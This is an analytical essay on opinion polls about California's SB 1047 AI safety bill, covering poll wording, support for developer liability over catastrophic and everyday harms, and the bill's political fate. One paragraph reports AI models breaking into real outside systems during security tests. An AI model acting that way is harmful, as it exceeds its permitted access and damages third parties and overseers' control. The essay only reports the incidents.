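Pollsters changed the arguments and the description of the bill at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. AIPI added opposing arguments and mentioned liability, while the Chamber left out the supporters' case and mentioned fines on startups. But the warning that companies might leave California can't have been decisive by itself, because AIPI's summer respondents also read it and most still supported the bill.

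A pollster could have separated the effect of the bill's description from the effect of the arguments by randomly assigning people to one of eight versions of the poll. Each version would have used either AIPI's or the Chamber's description, followed by no arguments, supporters' arguments, opponents' arguments or both. With 2,000 respondents, 1,000 would have read each description, and the margin of error on the difference between the descriptions would have been about 4.4 points before any weighting. Neither side published such a test. Each had already paid for a poll that suited its campaign and had little reason to find out how much of the result came from its own wording.

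The polls that presented both sides found similar leads for the bill. Supporters were ahead by 39 points in July, 40 in early August and 37 in the joint poll. The USC poll put them ahead by 42. This agreement is good evidence that the bill had clear net support among people who heard a reasonably fair account of it. How much the USC poll adds is uncertain without its wording, though its researchers had no declared stake in the bill. The polls with one-sided questions had very different results, with supporters ahead by 66 points in YouGov's poll and behind by 18 in the Chamber's.

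### The Guardian's six statewide polls

Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian in October 2024 that six statewide polls had presented arguments for and against the bill and found strong majorities in favor. He did not list them, but the six are most likely AIPI's three summer polls, its joint poll with Ball, the May poll by David Binder Research and the Latino Community Foundation's survey. All of these came from groups sympathetic to the bill, which matches his description.

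If those are the right six, only four clearly presented both sides. The published question from May contains no opposing argument, and the Latino Community Foundation's announcement does not include the text of its SB 1047 question.

Lovely's article does not mention the USC poll, which came out on September 30, the day after the veto. The poll would have better answered the charge that all the favorable polls came from the bill's allies, even though its 57 percent was lower than the figures he cited.

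### Liability, accountability and fines

Only AIPI's three summer polls described the bill as creating liability for catastrophic harm, so the range from 28 to 78 percent does not measure support for liability. The sponsors' polls, the Chamber's and the joint poll described accountability, fines and civil actions instead, and USC's summary mentions no legal consequences.

Support for liability as a separate provision was 70 percent in July and 80 percent in early August. This range is narrower than the one for the bill, but both figures come from the same pollster, which asked about liability as one provision in a list. No opponent or independent pollster appears to have asked Californians a comparable question about SB 1047, so it is unclear whether support for liability would have varied as much with wording as support for the bill did.

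### How many Californians had heard of the bill

No poll appears to have published a figure for how many Californians had heard of SB 1047. AIPI asked 15 questions in its July questionnaire, none of them about this. The Chamber asked how much people had heard about AI, and 87 percent answered "a lot" or "some", but those people had not necessarily heard of the bill.

Indirect evidence suggests that awareness of the bill was low. Respondents to AIPI's July poll read a description of the bill, both sides' arguments and eight of its provisions before they reached the question about their legislators' votes. Thirty-eight percent of them, and 48 percent of independents, were still not sure. AIPI acknowledged in August that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Coverage grew as the votes approached, so more people had probably heard of the bill by September.

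### Opinions about unfamiliar laws

Many people will give an opinion on a law they know nothing about. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. When the researchers first offered people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion, the share fell to around one in ten. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found similar shares for two real but obscure laws, on monetary control and agricultural trade. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policies that did not exist.

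Researchers have disagreed about what such answers mean. The political scientist Philip Converse thought that many people without a real opinion chose an answer more or less at random. Schuman and Presser found that people made an educated guess about what the law did, then judged the law on that basis. Answers about the obscure laws were related to people's confidence in the government, which would not happen if the answers were random. The British study found that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented law, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to.

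Unlike these experiments, the polls on SB 1047 told people what the bill supposedly did, so respondents did not have to guess from a title. In the polls that published enough figures to tell, between 72 and 90 percent took a side. Bishop's result therefore doesn't mean that a third of the answers about SB 1047 were meaningless. Someone who has just learned of a bill can sincerely approve of safety tests for dangerous technology, much as voters judge ballot measures from a short summary.

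A poll's description of a bill matters more when respondents don't know the bill. Voters who knew that SB 1047 covered only models costing over $100 million could have discounted the Chamber's claim about small startups, and those who knew about the outside audits could have noticed that the sponsors had left them out. People who had never heard of the bill could do neither. Smith cites a 1956 survey in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which 62 to 83 percent of people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still had an opinion on it.

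A tendency to agree with pollsters may have raised support in the favorable polls, but it can't explain the Chamber's results, in which more people opposed the proposal than supported it. Respondents seem to have paid attention to what they read, and the two campaigns gave them very different text.

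## Support for liability over catastrophes and over everyday harms

Majorities of Americans would hold AI companies liable for catastrophes, as well as for scams, fake political content and bad advice. The polls do not show that support is higher when the harm is catastrophic. In a February 2024 survey, the same respondents answered questions about several harms, and more of them favored liability for political fakes than for help with creating a virus. But the questions differed in so many ways that severity may have had little to do with that result.

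Support for liability could plausibly be higher for catastrophes or for everyday harms. A catastrophe hurts more people, and a developer that expects to pay for one has more reason to take precautions. But many catastrophe scenarios involve a terrorist or hacker who is far guiltier than the company whose model helped, and paying for all the damage could bankrupt a company over one mistake. Everyday harms are also easier to picture, since many people have come across a scam or a deepfake.

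### General questions from 2023

AIPI asked about liability for AI harms in general before SB 1047 existed. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters nationwide for AIPI on September 2–6, 2023. According to AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 73 percent thought AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create, and 11 percent thought they should not. In October, AIPI and Encode Justice polled 1,105 people in California on SB 294, Wiener's earlier bill. AIPI found that 63 percent favored liability and 14 percent opposed it.

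The 10-point difference in support is larger than the combined margin of error, √(3.2² + 4.4²) or 5.4 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. But the polls drew on different panels, and AIPI describes the California sample as "people", not voters, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Californians were less supportive of liability. The Californians were also less likely to take a side. Among those who did, 82 percent favored liability, compared with 87 percent nationally.

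AIPI's summaries of the two questions don't specify a harm, so one respondent could have been thinking of a chatbot that invents a criminal record for somebody and another of an engineered pandemic. The summaries also don't limit liability to careless developers, so the majorities may include both people who want liability only for negligence and people who want strict liability.

The 63 percent is hard to compare with the 70 and 80 percent of Californians who supported liability for catastrophic harms in AIPI's polls of July and early August 2024. Respondents in those polls had already read about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they judged liability as one item in a list of safety provisions. Outside California, support was instead higher for liability in general, at 73 percent in 2023, than for liability for catastrophic harms, at 68 percent when AIPI asked voters in ten congressional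 districts about bioweapons and mass casualties in January 2026.

### The MaxDiff ranking

In its press release on the October 2023 poll, AIPI wrote that preventing catastrophic outcomes, including biological terrorism and cyberattacks, was "a top priority for 71% Californians". That figure measures support for making prevention a priority, not support for liability. The 8-point difference between it and the 63 percent for liability in general therefore doesn't show greater support for liability over catastrophes.

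The 71 percent figure comes from MaxDiff (short for "maximum difference"), a technique for ranking options. MaxDiff surveys more often show four or five options at once, but according to a footnote to the release, respondents here saw two policy goals at a time, in random combinations, and chose the one they preferred. They chose preventing catastrophes in 71 percent of the pairs that included it.

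Every contest has one winner and one loser, so the average goal wins half the time, no matter how much people care about the goals overall. A goal can also win often without being anyone's top priority. If there are eight goals and every respondent ranks preventing catastrophes third, it loses to the two goals above it and beats the five below, so it wins five of its seven contests, or 71 percent.

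Respondents chose preventing human extinction in 61 percent of its contests, 10 points below preventing bioterrorism and cyberattacks, even though extinction would be far worse. They presumably considered how likely each outcome was as well as how bad. A person who puts bioterrorism first may want the government to prevent it through policing or laboratory controls, and may have no view on whether an AI developer should pay.

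### Political fakes, scams and viruses in one survey

On February 12, 2024, five days after Wiener introduced SB 1047, AIPI surveyed 1,103 voters nationwide, mainly about political deepfakes. New Hampshire residents had recently received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. AIPI asked respondents about the liability of ElevenLabs, which made the voice software. It also told them about a study by OpenAI of how much its own models increased the risk of bioterrorism.

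The table shows the results on liability that AIPI listed in its press release, in percent.

| Question | For liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose models people use to generate fake political content | 84 | 4 |
| Developers, when people use AI-generated content for scams and deceptive political tactics | 75 | — |
| Legislation making AI companies liable for political deepfakes | 70 | 13 |
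| The company whose model helps an individual create a virus | 67 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs, for the New Hampshire robocall | 66 | 14 |

Sampling chance can't explain the 17-point gap between fake political content and the virus. The same people answered both questions, so the earlier formula for the gap between two answers applies, with *a* as the share who favored liability only for political fakes and *b* as the share who favored it only for the virus. AIPI did not publish these shares, but *a* can't be more than 33 percent and *b* can't be more than 16 percent. The stated margin of error of 4.6 points implies an effective sample of about 450, so the margin on the gap is at most about 6 points.

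The press release contradicts itself on support for holding ElevenLabs liable. Its opening gives "more than 80%", but its list of results gives 66 percent, with 14 percent opposed. The lower figure is more plausible because it comes with a figure for opposition, and the higher one resembles the 84 percent for model makers in general. If 66 percent is right, support for liability was much lower for a named company than for model makers in general.

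It also describes the 13 percent on the virus question both as people who thought "just the individual" should be liable and as people who thought the company should not be. The difference affects how to read the result, because offering the individual's sole liability as an answer would have reminded respondents that someone else was to blame. The question about political fakes apparently did not do this.

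### Explanations for the 17-point gap

The other results in the same survey are the best reason to doubt that severity produced the gap. On fake political content, support was 84 percent when AIPI asked whether companies should be liable and 70 percent when it asked about legislation, though the harm was the same. The four results that involve political deception run from 66 to 84 percent, and the virus result lies within that range. Someone who compared the virus question with the ElevenLabs question would conclude that severity made no difference.

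The questions also differed in the role of the user. AIPI's virus question, as summarized, describes an individual who uses a model for "assist[ance]" with their own plan, while the question about political fakes mentions only companies and their models. Many people divide blame among everyone involved, so they could blame the company less when another wrongdoer is more visible. The model also contributes more to a political fake because it produces the false voice or picture itself, whereas a person who gets advice on making a virus still needs materials, equipment and skill.

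Familiarity could also matter. The robocall had been in the news, and most people understand what an imitation of the president's voice might do to an election, but they had probably not heard of OpenAI's bioterrorism study before the survey described it. Twenty percent took neither side on the virus question, compared with 12 percent on political fakes, so undecided respondents account for about half of the gap in support.

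In AIPI's summary, the virus question mentioned the creation of a virus but no outbreak or deaths, so it did not describe a catastrophe. Some respondents may have imagined a pandemic, while others may have wondered what harm there was to pay for. Fake political content is also not obviously a minor harm, since a voter could regard a stolen election as worse than a small outbreak.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel or how much they think a company should pay. Someone might want a voice-cloning company to pay a modest sum for a deceptive call and OpenAI to pay everything it has for a pandemic, but the poll would record the same answer for both. So the results are compatible with people caring much more about liability for catastrophes, even though fewer of them supported it.

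### Priorities and liability

In the September 2023 poll, 46 percent of voters wanted to focus on "powerful unknown threats" and 22 percent on "weaker known near term threats", according to AIPI. About a third chose neither. The result seems to favor a focus on catastrophes, but the options differed in both power and familiarity, so it is unclear how voters would have ranked a powerful threat that was already well understood.

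The question was also about attention, whereas liability determines who pays. A city council can spend more on flood defenses than on broken sidewalks and still have clearer rules about who compensates a pedestrian who breaks an ankle. The pedestrian can point to the crack and show a medical bill. A court has little basis for assigning liability for an unknown threat, because nobody can yet say what a careful company would have done about it.

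A voter might therefore want officials to focus on catastrophes through testing or licensing and leave scams to the courts. Another might consider scams a minor problem for the government but still want any company that enables one to pay the victim. In the same poll, 73 percent wanted AI companies to be liable for harms and only 46 percent put the powerful threats first, so at least 27 percent of voters supported liability without choosing those threats as the priority.

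### Bioweapons, cyberattacks and mass casualties in 2026

AIPI asked its most detailed question about liability for catastrophes in an online survey of 2,830 likely voters on January 17–21, 2026. The survey covered ten congressional districts that AIPI's press release, *New Polling*, describes as toss-ups. Only one of them, the 48th, is in California.

A question in AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026) was about holding AI companies "legally responsible" when people use their models to cause serious harm. Its examples were creating bioweapons, attacking critical infrastructure and enabling mass-casualty attacks, which are close to SB 1047's critical harms. Sixty-eight percent of respondents supported the policy, 15 percent opposed it, and 17 percent were not sure. Support was 74 percent among Democrats, 67 percent among Republicans and 64 percent among independents.

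Unlike the 2024 questions on SB 1047, this one included arguments about liability itself. Supporters expected liability to encourage safer systems and give victims "a path to justice". Critics warned that it would bring frivolous lawsuits, reduce innovation, and "unfairly punish developers for misuse by bad actors". The last objection is the most specific to catastrophes caused by criminals, and liability still led by 53 points. Liability for catastrophes can evidently keep majority support when voters hear a reasonable case against it, at least in these districts.

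Unlike AIPI's July 2024 description of SB 1047, the question did not specify whether the company had been careless. The result is therefore better evidence of support for liability over catastrophes in general than of support for the negligence-based liability that SB 1047 would have imposed.

Support in the same survey was 3 points higher for a protection against everyday harm than for liability over catastrophes, a difference small enough to be chance. Seventy-one percent of respondents supported a right to learn when an AI system makes an important decision about them and to ask for a human review, and 13 percent opposed it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of severity, because a human review costs a company much less than a lawsuit over mass casualties.

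Another question described a bill in Congress that would reduce liability for developers who voluntarily tested their most powerful systems before release. Companies that failed the tests would get no protection and would be easier to sue. Fifty-eight percent supported the bill and 23 percent opposed it. At least 26 percent of the sample must have supported both the bill and legal responsibility for catastrophes (68 + 58 − 100).

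These views are consistent. A person can want companies to pay for disasters and want to reward careful companies, which is roughly how negligence law works. But AIPI's question combined less liability for some companies with more for others, so the 58 percent does not show majority support for reducing liability. Respondents read the opponents' argument that the bill could slow American AI development and let China get ahead. They did not read the more obvious objection that people harmed by a model that had passed its tests might get less compensation.

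In June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between requiring guardrails for developers and placing "all responsibility for illegal activity" on users. Only 8 percent chose the second option, while 78 percent preferred guardrails. This is weak evidence on liability because the second option was called "No regulation" and also freed developers from safety rules. Support for it also depended on the alternative, since 17 percent chose it over a temporary ban on more powerful systems, according to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026).

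In the June survey, 68 percent of respondents preferred a formal government review before release, while 20 percent preferred to rely mostly on companies' own tests and have the government step in "mainly after problems occur". This is close to AIPI's result from August 2024, when 69 percent wanted SB 1047 to enforce standards before harm occurred.

### False, misleading and illegal advice

In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group asked 1,700 registered voters about a more ordinary kind of harm in an online survey for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group then campaigning against Senator Ted Cruz's AI proposals. Demand Progress reported in *Instead of Listening to Americans* that 62 percent wanted anyone hurt by an AI system's "false, misleading or illegal" advice to have a claim for damages against the company behind the system.

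This question was about claims by the injured person, whereas under SB 1047 only the Attorney General could have sued for damages. It covered cases ranging from a wrong tax tip to medical advice that kills someone. The 62 percent is 6 points below the January 2026 result for bioweapons and mass casualties. Because the two polls also differed in pollster, voters and wording, this gap may not mean that support for liability is slightly higher for catastrophes, which would be the opposite of the February 2024 pattern. AIPI's results changed by more than 6 points when it asked about political deepfakes in two ways.

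Demand Progress also found that 66 percent of voters thought people might use AI in dangerous ways within a few years, such as developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing someone. Because the question included both examples, the result can't show which worried voters more.

### The proposed liability shield in Illinois

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered bills that treated large and small harms in opposite ways. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), that bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, the same threshold as in SB 1047.

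A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have avoided paying for a catastrophe. In the earlier blackout example, the Attorney General or the utility would have had to prove that skipping the tests was reckless, which is harder than proving it was unreasonable.

A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. It would also have created a system for reporting catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. Anthropic supported this bill, while OpenAI had backed SB 3444, according to Fortune (2026). However, Miller (2026) reported in *It's just a bill* that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability protection in SB 3444.

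The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, polled people in Illinois on whether AI companies should be exempt from liability. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Wired that 90 percent opposed an exemption. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), which reprinted the interview, does not give the question's full wording or the sample size.

As Wisor described it, the question was much broader than SB 3444. The bill's exemption covered only critical harms and had conditions, whereas "exempt from liability" sounds as if a company could never have to pay for anything. People also tend to dislike special treatment for large companies in other industries. In *Voters Oppose Giving Big Oil Companies Immunity from Climate Lawsuits* (2026), the progressive polling firm Data for Progress reported that 65 percent of likely voters opposed a federal law shielding oil and gas companies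 from climate lawsuits. Much of the opposition in Illinois may therefore be a general dislike of immunity that has little to do with AI or catastrophes.

In AIPI's polling, 58 percent supported reduced liability after voluntary tests, which shows how much the conditions may matter. Voters can reject a blanket exemption but accept one that a company has to earn. The exemption in SB 3444 fell between the two, because it required companies to publish reports, which is less demanding than passing tests. A useful poll would have described those conditions and asked half the sample about catastrophes and the other half about injuries to a single child.

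### Other surveys on AI safety

Several recent surveys measured support for safety rules but provided little evidence on liability. Carnegie California (2025), a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, commissioned YouGov to interview 1,601 adults in the state between June 27 and July 24, 2025, in English and Spanish. It emphasized that Californians wanted companies to test their most advanced systems and provide detailed plans for preventing harm. These duties apply before an accident, and someone can support them without deciding who should pay afterward.

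Anthropic paid for a July 2026 poll of Massachusetts voters by the MassINC Polling Group. GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, reported that 75 percent of voters supported a state bill on AI safety and that support for the nine regulatory steps in the poll averaged 56 percent. One of the steps was a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but support for a penalty isn't support for compensating victims. GBH did not mention any question about liability for harm.

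John Basl, a philosopher at Northeastern University, told GBH that the poll probably underestimated people's concern because it focused on "big one-shot risks" rather than less visible ones, such as those from doctors and lawyers using AI. If he is right, surveys that mention only catastrophes could miss a good deal of support for liability over everyday harms.

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, surveyed one Massachusetts congressional district about both kinds of risk. Its *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed weakening the laws on catastrophic AI risks and on chatbots. Again, opposing the weakening of a safety law is not the same as supporting lawsuits.

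Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). The incidents could have changed opinion on who should pay for cyberattacks, but the main findings of two national polls taken afterward were about safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

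Ten days later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86 percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Fifty-two percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. If most people think of a catastrophe as something a person does with AI, pollsters asking about liability should make clear whether the developer would have to pay for that person's crime.

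### Experiments on severity and blame

In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster, students who heard about a parked car rolling down a hill held its owner more responsible when the consequences were worse. Some later experiments did not find this effect. Walster's students were also judging the owner of the car that did the damage, so the result may not apply to a company whose product a criminal misuses.

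Research on AI has more often varied who made a decision. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports two surveys, each with 200 participants, about AI and human agents involved in bail decisions. Participants assigned blame, liability and causal responsibility to AI systems and humans to a similar degree, although a court can't make a computer program pay damages. Their answers about liability also correlated with their answers about blame and causation. A respondent who tells a pollster that a company is "liable" may likewise mean that it helped cause the harm or deserves criticism, without thinking of a lawsuit.

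*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines who is responsible for harm in scenarios that differ widely in severity. In one, a student copies an AI system's answer to a math problem and gets it wrong. In another, someone seeking advice during a public health emergency receives false guidelines and shares them online, contributing to widespread harm. In a third, someone deliberately uses AI to run a misinformation campaign.

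The student and the person seeking health advice both act in good faith, so comparing them avoids one problem with AIPI's virus question. The scenarios still differ in more than severity, because only the health advice spreads to other people. The study is also mainly about the effect of describing AI in human terms, and responsibility is broader than a legal duty to pay.

### An experiment that would isolate severity

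A pollster could measure how severity affects support for liability by changing only the size of the harm. All respondents would read about a model that gave a criminal precise instructions for breaking into a computer system. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that the attack closed one shop and cost its owner $5,000. The other half would read that it shut down a power grid and caused $600 million of damage. Each person would see only one version, since people who saw both might try to keep their answers consistent.

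Another random split would show whether the developer's fault affects people's answers. Half of each group would read that the developer ran every test in its safety protocol, and the other half that managers skipped the tests to meet a launch date. If support for making the careful developer pay rose with the damage, people would favor something like strict liability for catastrophes, similar to the law on blasting with dynamite. If they wanted only the careless developer to pay, whatever the damage, their views would be closer to the negligence rule in SB 1047.

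After presenting the scenario, researchers should ask whether the developer ought to pay and what share of the loss it ought to cover. A share is more informative than a dollar amount, which would naturally be larger for the power grid. Researchers would also need small and large versions of other harms, such as a fraud against one retiree or a million bank customers, and a poison that sickens one family or a whole city. Otherwise the result might apply only to hacking.

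For two groups of *n* people each, with support of about *p* in both, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If support is around 70 percent, a survey of 2,000 people could measure the effect of severity to within 4 points before weighting. The margin would be 8 points for testing whether severity matters more for a careful developer than for a careless one, because that comparison uses four groups of 500. Reducing that margin to 4 points would take 8,000 people.

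AIPI could have tested how the severity of a harm affects support for liability without a special survey. Its January 2026 poll had an effective sample of about 1,670, so varying the harm in its question on legal responsibility would have measured the effect to within about 4.4 points.

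## What legislators and the governor did with the polls

The polls had little visible effect on SB 1047. Supporters and opponents both used them in lobbying, but Wiener weakened the bill days after a poll found that voters opposed the changes. Newsom then vetoed it, although every poll except the Chamber's had found more support than opposition.

### What the polls offered a politician

In July 2024, AIPI asked about two things a legislator might want to know, what constituents thought of the bill and whether they would remember the vote at the next election. The table shows the answers in percent.

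| Question | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How should your representatives in the legislature vote? | For | 47 | 56 | 38 | 39 |
| | Against | 15 | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| | Not sure | 38 | 34 | 48 | 36 |
| What should Newsom do if the bill passes? | Sign | 52 | 66 | 40 | 38 |
| | Veto | 14 | 7 | 13 | 28 |
| | Not sure | 34 | 27 | 47 | 33 |
| How would your representative's support for the bill affect your vote? | More likely to back them | 38 | 47 | 29 | 30 |
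| | More likely to oppose them | 16 | 11 | 15 | 25 |
| | No difference | 47 | 42 | 56 | 45 |

On the last question, supporting the bill appears to gain a legislator more votes than it loses, by 22 points. This figure probably overstates the gain, because people can use such a question to show that they like a policy, and few are likely to choose a candidate because of one AI bill. The gain was also largest among Democrats, most of whom would vote for a Democratic legislator anyway. Among Republicans it was only 5 points, which could be due to chance.

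Individual legislators also answer to a district, and a statewide poll provides very little information about any one district. California has 80 Assembly districts, so a sample of 1,000 includes about 12 people from each, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Weighting reduced the precision of AIPI's July sample to that of about 355 random respondents, or between four and five per district, which raises the margin to over 45 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 400 interviews in every Assembly district, or 32,000 in total.

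A legislator could still make a rough estimate of opinion in a district by assuming that members of each party think alike across the state. In a district where half the voters are Republicans, a quarter Democrats and a quarter independents, AIPI's July figures imply about 53 percent support and 25 percent opposition. So a Republican legislator had some reason to think the bill was acceptable to voters in such a district. But the estimate depends entirely on how AIPI described the bill, and the Chamber's poll, which described it differently, had no published results by party.

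Statewide polls were more relevant to Newsom than to legislators, since the whole state was his constituency. But California limits governors to two terms, and he was in his second, which ends in January 2027, so Californians could not vote him out over the bill. If he planned to run for president, he also had to think about voters and donors in the rest of the country.

### Polls in the lobbying campaigns

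AIPI designed its early August poll for use in the legislature. While lawmakers were considering the changes Anthropic had requested, AIPI asked respondents about them. In its press release, Colson said that policymakers "must take note of this undeniable public mandate", and AIPI described using polls to build relationships with lawmakers and establish itself as an expert on AI policy.

Wiener used polls sparingly at first. The only claim about polling in his office's press release on the Assembly vote, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, is in a quotation from Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who said that the "vast majority of Californians" supported the bill. The release on the Senate's final vote a day later, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, repeats most of the text but adds that public polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming,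 bipartisan support". Politico's newsletter had reported the Chamber's poll just before the Assembly vote, so the addition may have been a belated reply to it. It may also have been meant for Newsom, since the bill now needed only his signature.

Wiener's office also claimed that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. This claim probably came from AIPI's July poll, which the Future of Life Institute had publicized on July 23. Support among tech workers in that poll was 5 points higher than overall support, but the sample included too few of them for the difference to mean much. The result is good evidence only that tech workers did not overwhelmingly oppose the bill.

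On the other side, Rosenblatt addressed his memo on the Chamber's poll to "Interested Parties", a common heading for campaign memos meant to circulate. Politico's readers, who include many people in California politics, learned of these results and that other polls had found very different ones, as The American Prospect noted. Legislators could therefore find polling to support a vote for or against the bill.

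After the veto, the sponsors listed "77% of California voters" in the bill's coalition, alongside unions, researchers and actors. They also counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signatures on a petition. The calls are better evidence of strong feeling than the poll, because each caller had to make an effort, but the callers were a tiny fraction of the state's voters.

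### Reasons that legislators gave

Press accounts of the votes quote no legislator citing a poll as a reason. Before the Assembly vote, Devon Mathis, a Republican from Visalia, argued that the state had to "put guardrails" on AI companies and make sure they were responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*. The eight members of Congress who asked for a veto warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

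This is weak evidence that polls played no part. Politicians have a reason not to mention polls, since voting for a bill because it is popular may make them seem to have no convictions. A poll can also influence a legislator who already likes a bill by reassuring them that supporting it is politically safe.

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, while David Binder Research was still interviewing people for the earliest known poll on the bill, so that vote can't have been a response to polls on SB 1047. By the Senate's final vote on August 29, several favorable polls had come out and Wiener had made the bill milder, yet the noes had risen to 9. The industry's campaign and the opposition of prominent Democrats are more likely causes of that increase than public opinion.

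The writer Garrison Lovely suggested in The Guardian that the state's legislators were "genuinely reflecting" what their constituents wanted, or even moderating it. The votes fit that description, but legislators could have agreed with the public without learning its views from a poll. Most were Democrats, and Democrats among the public also favored the bill most.

### The August amendments

The amendments are the clearest case of lawmakers acting against a poll result. In early August, an AIPI poll found majorities in favor of enforcing standards before harm occurs and keeping the Frontier Model Division. Ten days later, Wiener agreed to drop the division and most of the penalties that could apply before harm occurs.

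Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that he had met some of the bill's fiercest critics, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Stanford professors. He said he had also met people with constructive criticism and had made significant changes in response to them. Companies could tell him which clauses they objected to and what they would accept in return, while polls could only show him that voters liked the clauses.

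The amendments may also have been a sensible trade. Wiener's bill already polled well, but he needed votes in the Assembly and Newsom's signature, and some industry support was useful for getting both. The changes brought him a letter from Anthropic's chief executive that came close to endorsing the bill. They were unlikely to reduce public support much, because few voters knew what was in the bill. AIPI found 70 percent support in late August, but it apparently used its old description of the bill, so the poll did not measure opinion of the amendments.

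The changes weakened the bill. Gary Marcus, a scientist, author and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that it had been "watered down" and that its remaining value was mainly symbolic. That goes too far, because the text still included damages, court orders and a duty of reasonable care. But anyone who hoped the state would punish carelessness before a disaster had lost most of what they wanted.

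### Newsom's stated reasons for the veto

Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

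Newsom added that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California and that he had just signed 17 other bills on AI, as Fortune (2024) reported.

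The objection about small models has some merit, since computing cost is an imperfect measure of danger. A specialized biology model might cost far less than $100 million and still help someone make a weapon. But that is a reason to widen the bill or add a second law, and a law on the largest models would not have kept legislators from doing either. The strength of the objection about basic functions depends on what a law is trying to control. For an AI system that screens job applicants, the risk comes from the use, so a rule about high-risk uses makes sense. A model that can explain how to attack a power grid is dangerous even if its developer sells it for writing emails, because a criminal can use the same model to plan an attack.

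In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the senator complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text, but that the governor's office had not engaged with his office during the legislative process.

None of these reasons is an objection to liability. Newsom also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", though "bad actors" could mean careless developers or the criminals who misuse their models. So the veto is poor evidence that he disagreed with the 70 to 80 percent of AIPI's respondents who wanted developers to be liable for catastrophes.

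The polls also provided little evidence about Newsom's main objection, because no published question asked whether the bill should cover smaller models. The closest was AIPI's July question about strictness, on which 25 percent thought the bill was not aggressive enough and 14 percent thought it was too aggressive. Newsom's veto message included criticisms that could appeal to either group.

### Donors, lobbyists and caution

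Supporters of the bill explained the veto differently. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argued that Newsom vetoed the bill to avoid alienating powerful technology investors before a run for president. Lovely also blamed the industry's lobbying, and thought Pelosi's statement had probably decided the outcome.

There is good evidence that the industry had access to Newsom. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the attempt to recall him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of the governor. Y Combinator, which funds startups, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom.

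The evidence that this changed Newsom's decision is weaker. The recall election was in 2021, three years before he decided. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that spending also covered dozens of other policies, and the period ended more than two months before the bill reached Newsom. Lovely calculated in The American Prospect that the three members of Congress who led the letter against the bill had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies that belonged to groups opposing the bill. That total includes donations from the companies' employees, and none of it went to Newsom.

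Newsom had also acted against the industry's wishes on other bills. That year he signed one limiting "addictive feeds" for children, which the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed. Its policy director, Todd O'Boyle, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom was not too close to the industry. O'Boyle had an obvious interest in saying so, but Newsom's signing of the children's bill supports his claim.

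Newsom may have agreed with the industry, and might have rejected SB 1047 even without pressure from donors. He had admired technology companies since his time in San Francisco politics, and he entered government partly because a city rule had made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. He had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks. At a technology conference in mid-September, he said he wanted to maintain California's "dominance" in AI but also felt responsible for addressing the more extreme dangers.

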